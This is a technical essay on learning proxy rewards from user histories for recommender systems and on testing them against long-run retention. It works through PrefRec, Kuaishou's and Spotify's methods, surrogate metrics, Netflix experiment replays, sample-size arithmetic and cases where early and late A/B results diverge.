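A composite metric can safely give no weight to a behaviour that always moved with another in past tests, because including both would add little information. If the composite is then used as a reward, however, the policy loses nothing by letting the unweighted behaviour decline. Anyone using it this way would need to review the behaviours it left out and decide which ones the policy must not let decline.

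The right weights for judging a test also depend on its size. In the example of proxies A and B, A's weight was 18 per cent for the small test and 83 per cent for the large one. A reward has no test size to put into the formula. An engineer could leave out the noise term, reasoning that training averages over millions of recommendations, and A's weight would then be about 88 per cent. But the policy also has to judge new titles after only a few hundred responses, and for those a less accurate signal with less noise might be better. The formula can't be used to choose between these weights, because it assumes a single decision about a whole test, and a policy makes a separate decision for each title and user.

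## Learning the reward from whole user histories

From the start, reinforcement learning treats each of those decisions separately. It trains on trajectories, each of which records one user's visits in order. Each step includes the state $s_t$ (what the system knew about the user at step $t$), the recommendation $a_t$, and what happened afterwards. If the user later comes back, the algorithm divides the credit among the earlier recommendations.

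### Crediting a return to earlier sessions

Suppose someone uses a streaming app on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and returns the following week. The return has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. The simplest way to credit the earlier sessions is discounting, which multiplies the credit by a factor $\gamma$ at each step back, as in Pinterest's deeper-session reward. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 per session, Thursday's session gets a credit of 1, Tuesday's gets 0.9 and Monday's gets 0.81.

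Discounting considers only the timing, so Thursday's session would get the most credit even if it was dreadful. A value function makes a better estimate possible. It predicts the total discounted reward that will follow a recommendation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right],$$

where the policy $\pi$ makes all the later choices. Leaving out the discount, suppose the value function puts this user's chance of returning at 40 per cent before Monday's session, 50 per cent after it, 45 per cent after Tuesday's and 70 per cent after Thursday's. Monday's session then gets 10 points of credit, Tuesday's loses 5 and Thursday's gets 25. The other 30 points belong to no session, because the return was still uncertain when the user closed the app on Thursday.

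The algorithm learns these predictions by making each one consistent with the next. The value before a session should equal the average value after it, plus any reward in between. Training therefore works backwards from a return, first to the kind of Thursday session that tends to precede it, then to the kind of Tuesday session that tends to precede that Thursday session.

A value function of this sort is already a learned proxy reward, since a recommender that picks the item with the highest $Q(s,a)$ maximises a score learned from later returns. If the trajectories come from ordinary logs, the score will include the confounding in those logs.

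### PrefRec: ranking pairs of histories

*PrefRec*, developed at Nanyang Technological University and Kuaishou, is the closest published method to a fully automatic proxy reward. It starts from the observation that it is easy to tell which of two user histories is better, even if nobody can say what a single recommendation was worth. For example, a history in which the user opens the app more and more often is better than one in which visits become less frequent. A neural network called a reward model learns from many such comparisons to score individual recommendations, and a policy then trains on those scores.

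Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's score for recommending $a$ in state $s$. The method assumes that a judge who compares trajectories $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ will prefer $\sigma^1$ with probability

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into ratings. If the scores add up to 3 in one history and 2 in the other, the judge should prefer the higher-scoring history 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss

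$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y(0)\log P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]+y(1)\log P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]\,\big],$$

where the label $y$ is $(1,0)$ if the judge preferred $\sigma^0$, $(0,1)$ if they preferred $\sigma^1$, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the higher-scoring history and 1.31 if not.

A single comparison between two histories gives information only about their total rewards. One history might rank higher because of one excellent recommendation or because all its recommendations were slightly better, and the loss would be the same in both cases. The reward model can learn to distinguish these cases only from states and recommendations that appear repeatedly in the higher-ranked histories.

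The paper's full title mentions human preferences, but in the experiments a script supplied the labels. The data were the complete histories of about 100,000 users of a short-video platform over several months, with more than 25 million requests for recommendations. The researchers sampled 20,000 pairs of users and took a stretch of 100 requests from each user's history. The script gave every session a level from 0 to 5 and preferred the stretch with the higher total. For session $i$, the levels were

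$$L_i^{\text{depth}}=\left\lfloor\frac{\delta_i}{\bar\delta}\right\rfloor,\qquad L_i^{\text{frequency}}=\left\lfloor\frac{\bar\epsilon}{\epsilon_i}\right\rfloor,$$

with anything above 5 counted as 5. Here $\delta_i$ is the number of requests in the session, $\epsilon_i$ is the time before the user came back, and $\bar\delta$ and $\bar\epsilon$ are the same user's averages. The brackets mean rounding down.

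Comparing users with their own averages is sensible because it keeps heavy users from scoring higher automatically. But the frequency formula can score a burst of visits followed by a long absence above regular visits. Suppose two people each make ten visits in 100 hours, with ten requests per visit. One returns every 10 hours and gets level 1 each time, for a total of 10. The other returns after an hour nine times and then stays away for 91 hours. Their average gap is also 10 hours, so they get level 5 nine times and level 0 once, for a total of 45. The script would rank the second history higher, although a company worried about retention might well prefer the first.

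So people still write a formula and can still get it wrong, but the formula now evaluates whole histories, and the reward model uses those evaluations to infer a reward for each recommendation. The researchers suggest that crowdsourced workers could evaluate the histories instead. That might avoid oddities like this one, but the workers would still need to be told what counts as a good history.

To train the policy, the researchers fitted a value function to the learned rewards. A policy trained on logs tends to drift towards recommendations that are rare in them, where predictions are least reliable. The researchers therefore estimated the value of each state from logged recommendations, but set the estimate above their average by giving errors a weight of 0.7 when the estimate was too low and 0.3 when it was too high. The discount was 0.9 per request, so a reward 20 requests later counted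 for only 12 per cent of its value. As a result, the policy mostly optimised for the next 20 requests, although the reward model scored stretches of 100.

The researchers evaluated the policy on logs from users held out of training. For each user, they averaged the levels of the recorded sessions, giving more weight to sessions in which the new policy would probably have made the same recommendations.

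| Task | Copying the logged recommendations | Best competing algorithm | *PrefRec* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session depth | 0.320 | 0.350 | 0.423 |
| Visiting frequency | 0.641 | 1.141 | 1.771 |
| Both | 0.535 | 1.064 | 1.379 |

These are gains of 21, 55 and 30 per cent over the best competitor, but the competing reinforcement learning algorithms trained on the same learned rewards. The results therefore mainly compare ways of optimising those rewards, and don't show that learned rewards are better than hand-designed ones. The evaluation also uses the same levels that the script used for its labels, so it doesn't measure retention independently.

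Better recommendations seem unlikely to nearly triple the existing system's frequency score, so part of the gain may come from the evaluation. Suppose a user had one session at level 4 and one at level 0, and their return depended entirely on their free time. A policy that was three times as likely to agree with the logs in the first session as in the second would score 3, while one that was equally likely to agree in both would score 2, even though neither would have changed when the user came back. The researchers didn't run a live test, which is the only way to settle the question.

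### Kuaishou: rewarding a quick return

Kuaishou has run live tests of a more direct approach. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a policy to minimise the time between one session and the next. The return time appears as a penalty on the last request of each session, and the policy minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-1}T(s_i),$$

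where $T(s_i)$ is the time between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next. The discount applies only between sessions, at 0.95. If it applied to every request, then with 20 requests per session, the first request on Monday in the earlier example would get less than 5 per cent of the credit for a return after Thursday.

Kuaishou already has models that predict eight responses to each video, such as watch time, likes and comments. At every request, the policy chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each predicted response, and the system shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. The policy therefore learns weights that an engineer would otherwise set by hand, and it can vary them by user and request. Choosing eight numbers is also much easier than choosing among millions of videos. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards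 Learning* lists the enormous number of possible actions as one reason reinforcement learning is hard to deploy.

Return times vary for many reasons unrelated to recommendations, so Cai and colleagues divided each one by a predicted return time. Suppose the cut-off for a quick return is 20 hours. If an active user has a predicted 75 per cent chance of returning sooner, the predicted time is $0.25\times20=5$ hours. For a less active user with a 20 per cent chance, it is 16 hours. If both return after 8 hours, their penalties are 1.6 and 0.5. This removes some of the difference between active and inactive users, but if the prediction also uses what happened during the session, it could remove part of the recommendations' effect. Cai and colleagues also trained separate policies for active and inactive users.

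The return signal still wasn't enough by itself, so the policy also maximised an immediate reward, made up of watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, and a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In this formula, a like counts as much as one second of viewing. Cai and colleagues gave the return and immediate parts equal weight. Without rescaling, watch time would dominate, because a minute of viewing adds 60 while the penalty for a late return can't exceed 3. They may have rescaled the two parts, but either way people chose how much a quick return counted relative to more viewing.

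The method has a better causal basis than one that learns from ordinary logs, because the policy draws its weights at random for each request, from a range around its preferred values. Similar users therefore sometimes get different rankings by chance. But each request has a tiny effect on when someone returns, so much of the value function's accuracy could still come from differences between users.

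Before the live test, Cai and colleagues tried the method in a simulator built from KuaiRand, a public set of Kuaishou logs. Next-day retention was 0.618, compared with 0.587 for the cross-entropy method, which searches for good ranking weights by trial and error. The average return time was 1.89 days, compared with 2.04. A basic version that accounted for several future returns did better than one that accounted for only the next.

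In the live test, which ran for more than 100 days against the same alternative, people opened the app 0.450 per cent more often. Daily users rose by 0.2 per cent, next-day retention by 0.053 per cent and seven-day retention by 0.063 per cent. Most of the gains came in a sharp rise between days 80 and 100. The researchers attribute this rise to continued training but don't explain why it happened so late. Kuaishou has since launched the system fully.

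The simulated gain in next-day retention was 5.3 per cent, a hundred times the live gain. A simulator fitted to logs models correlations in them as causal, so a policy can improve simulated retention by exploiting correlations that aren't causal for real users.

### Spotify: rewarding recurring habits

It is hard to measure a single recommendation's effect on a listener's overall behaviour. Maystre and colleagues showed this with data from Spotify's banner test. They tried to distinguish the old policy from the new one by users' total podcast listening over 60 days, but couldn't, even with 2.56 million recommendations. The standard error was more than 350 times as large as with their own method, so matching that method's precision would take about 120,000 times as much data.

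Maystre and colleagues made the problem easier by adopting a hypothesis. They assumed that recommendations matter in the long term mainly because they help people form habits with particular shows. The value of recommending a show is then

$$\big[P(\text{listen}\mid\text{recommended})-P(\text{listen}\mid\text{not recommended})\big]\times\big[1+\gamma V^{+}-\gamma V^{-}\big],$$

plus a term that is the same for every show. $V^+$ is the expected number of later days on which the user plays the show if they listen today, and $V^-$ is the expected number if they don't.

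Because of the subtraction, a recommendation gets no credit for listening that would have happened anyway. For shows the user has never played, the subtracted terms are close to zero, so the score is approximately the one used in the banner test, which is the probability of a listen multiplied by one plus the expected number of later days on which the user returns. If 5 per cent of people would try show A and those people would return on 2 days on average, its score is $0.05\times3=0.15$. If 3 per cent would try show B and those people would return on 9 days on average, its score is $0.03\times10=0.30$, so the policy recommends B.

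To estimate the number of later days, the researchers took everyone who had discovered a show anywhere in the app more than 60 days earlier, and fitted a regression on a numerical description of their tastes. This provided far more data than the banner alone, but it assumed that a first listen has the same consequences however the user found the show. Someone who searched for a podcast might be much keener on it than someone who tapped a banner. The researchers used the test to check this assumption, and the predictions almost perfectly matched what banner listeners went on to do.

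Two further assumptions are harder to defend. The first is that the old policy had some chance of recommending every eligible show in every situation, since otherwise the logs can't provide a fair comparison. The second is that recommending one show doesn't change how much people listen to another. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that the second is probably false, since a good recommendation may replace other listening and a bad one may make someone close the app. Total listening increased in their larger test, which suggests that the recommendations didn't only replace other listening.

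The nine-week test raised total podcast listening by 1.7 per cent. Listening to newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2 per cent over the first six weeks, and 5.4 per cent more people found a show that they played on at least three days for at least two hours in total. For podcasts that people already know, Spotify has only an offline analysis, which suggests that recommendations often have the most effect on people who haven't listened much recently, since regular listeners would play the show anyway.

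These effects are much larger than Kuaishou's, but they are on listening rather than retention. In the theory, every user is equally likely to leave on any given day, whatever the system recommends. Spotify's algorithm can therefore learn which shows become habits, but it can't learn whether habits keep people subscribed, so the researchers assumed that they do.

### Newer systems

Since 2023, researchers have tried several other ways to credit earlier recommendations for a user's return. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, trained a policy to produce sessions in proportion to their reward, so that a session with twice the reward is twice as likely. Each possible recommendation has a flow, which is the total reward of the sessions that could follow from it. If one recommendation has a flow of 6 and another has a flow of 2, the policy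 chooses the first 75 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to settle on the better one, so the flow method keeps more variety.

The reward for a whole session was

$$R=\mathcal{R}\cdot\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_t r_t\Big).$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is one divided by the time until the user returns, and $r_t$ is the immediate reward, which in the live test was based on watch time. People chose $\alpha$, the weight given to immediate rewards. In a simulator, leaving out the immediate rewards reduced clicks by 45 per cent and made users take 4.7 per cent longer to return. A delayed signal may provide too little information to train on alone, even if the operator only wants retention.

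In the same simulator, the return time was 1.50 days with the flow method, compared with 1.79 days with Kuaishou's 2023 method. Gains in live tests were again far smaller. Compared with fixed ranking weights, the flow method raised next-day retention by 0.015 per cent and watch time by 0.558 per cent. At a later ranking stage, where the existing system already used reinforcement learning, it raised watch time by 0.224 per cent, but the 0.002 per cent increase in retention was not statistically significant. Less active users gained more, at 0.069 and 0.056 per cent.

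*Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (2024) applies decision transformers, which don't estimate a value function, to retention. During training, the model is given each state and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that point to the end of the trajectory, and learns to predict which recommendation the system made. To use it, an operator enters a high return-to-go, and the model outputs the recommendation it associates with that return.

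The weakness is that a good outcome can be due to luck. Suppose that after item A, one user in ten makes ten more visits and the rest make none, while everyone who sees item B makes three. If the operator asks for ten visits, the model will recommend A, because only A has been followed by ten visits, even though B leads to three times as many visits on average. The same error occurs if the users who made ten visits did so because they had free time.

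Later versions give operators more control. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) predicts the range of realistic returns for each user, so an operator can request, for example, a return in the top tenth. *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer* (2025) adds objectives such as diversity, which are properties of a whole trajectory. In both, people still choose the objectives, and even when the requested return is realistic, the high returns in the training data can come from luck rather than good recommendations.

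Other recent systems report gains in retention without training on return times. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system at Kuaishou that tries to increase the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a video maker. In a test on 20 per cent of short-video users, weekly retention rose by 0.021 per cent. (The paper equates a gain of this size with millions of additional active users, but 0.021 per cent of even a billion people is only 210,000.)

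*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a generative recommender at Kwai Brazil, in which a neural network generates candidate videos directly. The team added separate components for watch time, sharing and new content, and set a quota for each. In a seven-day test, the number of users still active on day seven rose by 0.19 per cent.

| System | Trained on return times? | Next-day retention | Seven-day or weekly retention |
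|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | +0.053% | +0.063% |
| Liu and colleagues, against fixed weights | Yes | +0.015% | not reported |
| Liu and colleagues, against reinforcement learning | Yes | +0.002% (not significant) | not reported |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | No | not reported | +0.021% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | No | +0.12% | +0.19% |

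The largest gains came from a system whose objectives people chose by hand. This doesn't show that training on returns is the worse approach, because the services and existing systems differed and a week is a short test. But it gives little support for the extra complexity. Each test compared two complete systems, so even the gains at Kuaishou in 2023 might have come more from the immediate rewards or better optimisation than from the return signal. To isolate that signal's effect, a company would have to run the same system live with and without it. Better scores from a learned reward model can't replace such a test, because *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that they need not produce measurable gains in engagement.

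### Inferring satisfaction without retention labels

Microsoft's *Inferring rewards through interaction* describes interaction-grounded learning, which tries to infer from people's responses whether a recommendation satisfied them, without anyone specifying which responses count as good. One person may press "like" when they enjoy an article, while another just reads to the end. The method does not use retention.

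To make this possible, the method assumes that an item affects a given user's response only by satisfying them or not, so differences in how the user responds to different items must carry information about satisfaction. The algorithm also needs a way to tell good responses from bad ones, such as the assumption that randomly chosen items rarely satisfy anyone. The first assumption is doubtful for many recommenders, because people are more likely to finish a short video than a long one even if they like both equally. Even if the method identified satisfaction perfectly, the operator would still have to find out whether satisfied users stay.

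## Testing a learned proxy against long-run retention

To find out whether a learned reward makes users stay, an operator eventually has to run a long experiment. Cheaper checks can rule out bad rewards before then, so a team would normally work in this order:

1. Check that the reward predicts later retention among users whose data the team did not use to fit it.
2. Replay past A/B tests, using the average reward per user as a proxy metric, and compare the launches it would have led to with the long-run results.
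3. Train a policy on the reward and compare it with the current policy in a live A/B test.
4. Launch the new policy, but keep a holdout on the old one for months.

### Why better scores on old data are not enough

Testing whether the proxy predicts retention for held-out users is quick, and it will catch a reward that only fits noise. It will miss a confounded reward, because the held-out users have the same confounding. It also can't show what a policy will do to earn the reward.

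Netflix often runs into this second problem. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) report that better input features or neural network designs often improve a model's score on historical data, such as its AUC, but that measures of long-term satisfaction are often flat or even negative in A/B tests. They usually attribute this to the proxy reward. The historical score measures how well the model predicts that reward, so a more accurate model produces more of whatever the reward counts. If it counts plays, the new model will be better at finding titles that people start, including misleading ones that the old model had mistakenly ranked too low.

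Pan and colleagues still consider the model's improvement real, and they try to recover its benefit by refining the reward until the A/B test turns positive. So a reward that worked with one model needs testing again with a more accurate one.

Scores from historical data can be too low as well as too high. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes a typical offline experiment. The team might take 100 variants of a ranking algorithm, have each one rank the catalogue using data up to two days ago, and check how highly it placed the videos that members have played since. This assumes that members would have played the same videos whatever Netflix had shown them. A variant that would have recommended very different videos scores badly, because members never saw its recommendations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found historical scores less predictive of A/B test results than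 they would have liked.

### Replaying past experiments

A replay starts from a launch rule, such as launching any version that significantly raises the proxy. The analyst applies the rule to each past test and adds up the long-run effects of the versions it would have launched. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a replay of 123 tests at Netflix. The researchers chose tests similar to those the company expected to run, and compared launch rules based on the existing proxy metric with rules based on a new one. The new metric did better, and Netflix adopted it. When the paper appeared, the company had computed the new metric for 257 A/B tests.

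Correlated noise can bias a replay, as it can a regression across tests. If a treatment group happens to contain more heavy users, they can both trigger a launch and make it look successful. Splitting each test's users helps here too, using one half to decide whether to launch and the other to measure the result.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, carried out a large comparison of this kind at Netflix. The 200 tests, all of personalisation algorithms, had 1,098 test arms between them. For each arm, the researchers knew the effect on a daily outcome averaged over 63 days, and they checked whether the first 14 days would have led to the same conclusion. They predicted each member's 63-day average with a linear model,

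$$\hat\mu_i=\hat\beta_0+\hat\beta_1Y_{i,1}+\hat\beta_2Y_{i,2}+\dots+\hat\beta_{14}Y_{i,14},$$

where $Y_{i,t}$ is the outcome for member $i$ on day $t$. They fitted the weights either to the same members' behaviour before the test or to data from a similar test, and the two versions gave much the same results.

The effect for each arm could be significantly positive, significantly negative or neither. The 14-day and 63-day conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues then supposed that Netflix would launch every version with a significantly positive effect. Using the 14-day estimates, Netflix would have launched 65 per cent of the versions with a significantly positive 63-day effect (the recall) and none with a significantly negative one. Of the versions it would have launched, 79 per cent had a significantly positive 63-day effect (the precision).

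For every 100 versions worth launching, the two-week rule would launch 65, plus about 17 others whose effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Netflix would need about 53 per cent more tests to find as many good versions as before, but cutting each test from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. This favours short tests if the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones.

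The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that called every version neutral would have agreed that often. The figure must be approximate, because about 86.5 per cent of the 14-day results were not significant, and two sets of results with those shares can agree at most 92.5 per cent of the time. The first 14 days also make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average, so some of the agreement is automatic. A version that began to drive members away in the fourth month would have counted as a success.

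None of this validates a reward. A reward with the wrong relative weights can still lead to the right launch decisions, and the archive contains no policy trained on the new reward. Suppose a company trained all its past policies on plays and completions, and its learned reward gives a large weight to saving a title for later. In the archive, people mostly saved titles because they meant to watch them. A policy rewarded for saves may learn to recommend long, worthy documentaries that people save and never open, and the company can only find out by training the policy and trying it.

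### The autosurrogate as a baseline

Before running a live test, a team should check whether its proxy predicts long-run treatment effects better than an autosurrogate does. An autosurrogate is the long-run metric measured over a shorter period, such as seven-day activity in place of six-month activity, and it needs no model or weights. For a fair comparison, the team should evaluate both on the same past tests, using the same users and the same number of days.

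Practitioners at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe broadly agreed that the autosurrogate is often hard to beat. They were mostly judging whether it leads to the same decision as the long-run result, which is an easier standard than estimating the size of the effect. Netflix's replay suggests one reason it is hard to beat, which is that if a metric's early values already lead to nearly the same decisions as its later ones, a more elaborate proxy can improve little on them.

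They also named cases where the autosurrogate does poorly. Some metrics have no obvious short-term version, such as the share of users active in a month when the test lasts two weeks. Some outcomes, such as travel bookings, are rare, so earlier signs of intent are more useful. The autosurrogate may also mislead when a change trades engagement against revenue, or when a product is new. Monthly subscriptions pose a similar problem, because fewer than half of subscribers will reach a renewal date during a two-week test. A learned proxy would probably help most on services like these.

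A learned proxy may do better than the autosurrogate in small tests but worse in large ones, because the autosurrogate is relatively insensitive.

A learned reward that predicts long-run retention less well than the autosurrogate, seven-day activity, may still be useful, because seven-day activity can't score individual recommendations and so can't train a policy in the same way. But in that case the team should judge the live test by the autosurrogate, not the new reward.

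### The live test

In the live test, the two policies should use the same model, input features and training procedure, so that they differ only in the reward. Wang and colleagues describe how Google tested its two log-derived behaviours this way. The new policy will nearly always score higher on the reward it was trained on, so the useful results are the changes in other measures, including long-run retention.

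Gomez-Uribe and Hunt look for improvement at three levels: more use of the part of the product that changed, more viewing overall, and more members staying. Netflix's tests improved the first more often than the second, and the second more often than the third. For example, one row on the home page can gain plays by taking them from other rows. When retention rose but engagement didn't, Netflix suspected chance and repeated the test, and the gain usually disappeared.

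The result also depends on which users are in the test. A new policy shows existing members titles they had never come across, which can raise their viewing for a while even if its choices are no better. Testing on new members avoids this effect because they never used the old version, but there are fewer of them. In 2015 they also started with a free month, so Netflix had to wait until a month after the last one joined to measure their retention accurately.

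A policy that keeps learning during the test may also behave differently after launch. If only 1 per cent of users receive it and it trains on everyone's data, it learns almost entirely from responses to the old policy. After launch, it will learn from responses to its own choices. The team could train it only on data from the users who receive it, but then it would have far less data than after launch. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem.

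### How many users a retention test needs

Suppose that half of a service's users stay for the period of interest, and the team wants to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. If $p$ is the retention rate and $\delta$ is the change, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(z_{\text{sig}}+z_{\text{power}})^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

users. For a 5 per cent significance level, $z_{\text{sig}}$ is 1.96. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. So

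$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.001^2}\approx 3.9\text{ million}.$$

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt give roughly 2 million for the same case. Their calculation includes the 1.96 but not the 0.84, so it gives the size at which an observed difference of 0.1 points would just be significant. If the true effect were 0.1 points, about half of tests of that size would miss it. The rest would overstate it by about 40 per cent on average, because only estimates of at least 0.1 points would be significant.

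The test needs the most users when the retention rate is 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, each group needs 2.5 million users, and at 95 per cent about 750,000. But a gain of 0.1 percentage points is harder to achieve at 95 per cent, because the new policy would have to prevent one in 50 departures, compared with one in 500 when half of all users leave.

The calculation assumes that the whole effect is present when the team measures it. Participants at the workshop reported that a change in content ranking can take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily active users. If retention responded at the same rate and approached its final level exponentially, the team would measure only 28 per cent of the effect after 14 days. A final effect of 0.1 points would then measure 0.028 points, and each group would need about 51 million users to detect it. After 90 days, 87.5 per cent of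 the effect would be present, and each group would need about 5 million.

Few services can run even the smaller of those tests. With 500,000 users in each group and a retention rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.2 percentage points on either side of the estimated difference. An estimate of no change would therefore be compatible with losing about one user in 500, so a team that reports only that retention "did not change significantly" may have learned very little.

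### When the long run reverses the short run

A holdout lets the company keep measuring after the launch. Companies typically use holdouts to judge a team's work over six to twelve months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on an earlier workshop with 18 participants.

For most changes, the extra months alter the size of the effect but not its direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review at Microsoft that found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised daily active users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent in the long run. Other effects grow over time, as when YouTube made its home page recommendations more diverse and the resulting increase in daily viewers was still growing after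 more than four months.

The exceptions include the Facebook and YouTube cases that illustrated the surrogate paradox:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking of posts | After one month, activity up on most measures, and posts seen up by about 0.4% | After two years, activity down |
| Facebook filtered notifications to send only relevant ones | Time spent down | After a year, time spent up |
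| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time down by 0.5% | By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above a holdout's |
| Bing made its search results worse on purpose | For three days, sessions per user up | After almost two weeks, sessions per user significantly down |

The evidence for the first three is second-hand. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's one-month figure from a leaked company document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from a remark by Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, quoted in a book by John Doerr. Sigerson and colleagues repeat both cases from the earlier report, so the two workshop papers aren't independent evidence. They take the notification case from a Facebook blog post and don't say how large the changes were. Neither paper gives confidence intervals.

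The two-year result at Facebook has another possible explanation. If Facebook kept improving its quality signals for everyone else during the experiment, the users without them were missing more by the end than at the start. The later fall could then reflect improvements made after the experiment began, as well as a delayed reaction to the original change. Sigerson and colleagues warn that many long experiments change in this way.

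The Bing experiment is much better documented. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) split 2.2 million US users into two roughly equal groups for 47 days in early 2011. One group got results from an older, less sophisticated ranking algorithm. A user in that group who typed "yahoo email", for example, got the Yahoo home page first, followed by two fairly irrelevant pages.

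The number of sessions per user rose for three days and then declined, although the team had expected people to search less. The cumulative difference took almost two weeks to become significantly negative. People had to reword their searches to find what they wanted, so they made 3.66 different queries per session on the first day, compared with 3.57 in the other group. Over the whole experiment, they searched on slightly fewer days (4.500 compared with 4.515, $p=0.004$). The average time between a user's first and last active day did not differ significantly, so people seem to have used Bing less often without giving it up.

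Song and colleagues then looked at about 5,000 people in each group who first entered a badly affected query after the third week. Those who got the worse results started 5 per cent fewer sessions over the next few days, and 20 per cent fewer at the worst point. They also began to use Bing for easier tasks. The share of queries for a known website, such as Facebook, rose from about 40 per cent to as much as 64 per cent.

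This reversal was quick enough for an ordinary two-week test to catch, unlike Facebook's. Another short-run measure, the share of successful queries, would have beaten the autosurrogate here. A query counted as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, and the share fell as soon as the results got worse. A learned reward based on the number of queries would have favoured the worse results, but one based on this share would have given the right answer in the first few days.

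### Why content quality is the main risk

Workshop participants associated reversals with changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from players of games, and some pricing experiments. Of these, a learned reward could most easily cause changes to content quality. Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that quality scores and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, and an internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be of low quality by the company's own scoring.

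Most platforms therefore give quality substantial weight in their ranking formulas and accept some short-run loss of engagement. If a learned reward replaces such a formula, or weights engagement so heavily that the quality terms no longer matter, the company has in effect repeated Facebook's experiment on all its users, though the first month's results may look good.

The example closest to a change of reward is from YouTube, which in 2012 stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term, so a team judging the new objective by clicks would have rejected it.

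### Counting the users who left

A long holdout can also mislead if the analyst averages only over people who are still active. Suppose 900 users watch ten hours a week and 100 watch one hour. The average is 9.1 hours. If a policy drives away the 100 light users, the average among those who remain rises to 10 hours, although the service has lost a tenth of its users and total viewing has fallen.

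Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulated a similar problem for a streaming service that shows an advertisement between streams. They took two weeks of clicks from 41,768 real users, all on the same version of the product, and added an artificial increase in advertising clicks that faded as people learned to ignore the advertisements. They also made about a fifth of the treated users eventually leave. In the first week, clicks were up by an average of 0.32. The estimated long-run effect on each active user was close to zero, at 0.02, but the estimated change in each user's total future clicks, which allowed for people leaving, was −0.70. A company that looked only at the first two numbers might have launched the advertisements.

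The researchers built the departures into the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But it shows why a holdout should compare everyone originally assigned to each group, counting those who left as zero.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

Before the live test began, the team should have written down its definition of retention and the smallest change that would count as success. Otherwise it can choose whichever retention window makes the result look best. For the replay, a reviewer needs both the learned reward's results and the autosurrogate's results on tests that the team did not use to fit the reward. The number of those tests with a significant long-run effect is as important as the rate of agreement, because agreement is easy on tests that had no effect.

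People should be able to read the weights. Participants at the later workshop were sceptical of black-box proxies, because decision-makers need to know why a proxy moved. Readable weights can also be compared with shared experience. A common view at the earlier workshop was that more active engagement is worth more for retention. On this view, a long comment is worth more than a short one, a repost with text more than one without, and actions such as bookmarking or following more than passive ones. This is opinion and may not hold on every service, but a team whose reward values a short comment above a long one should be able to explain why.

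A reviewer should also ask how the reward correlates with content quality, and whether the team measured this on a random sample of the catalogue. Items that people saw in a ranked feed would give a biased correlation. If the feed selects for both engagement and quality, an item low in one must be high in the other to appear, so the two will look negatively related among the items shown even if they are unrelated in the catalogue.

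The live results should include separate figures for new, occasional and frequent users. Pinterest's one-second threshold passed its first test because the harm to less active users did not show in the overall figures. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an overall change of 1 per cent may come from a 10 per cent change among a tenth of users, although some participants thought that most ranking changes affect most groups in similar proportions. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes an audit that scores how reliable an existing proxy is and finds the groups of users for whom it fails. For retention, the team should report the confidence interval, even if the test found no clear change.

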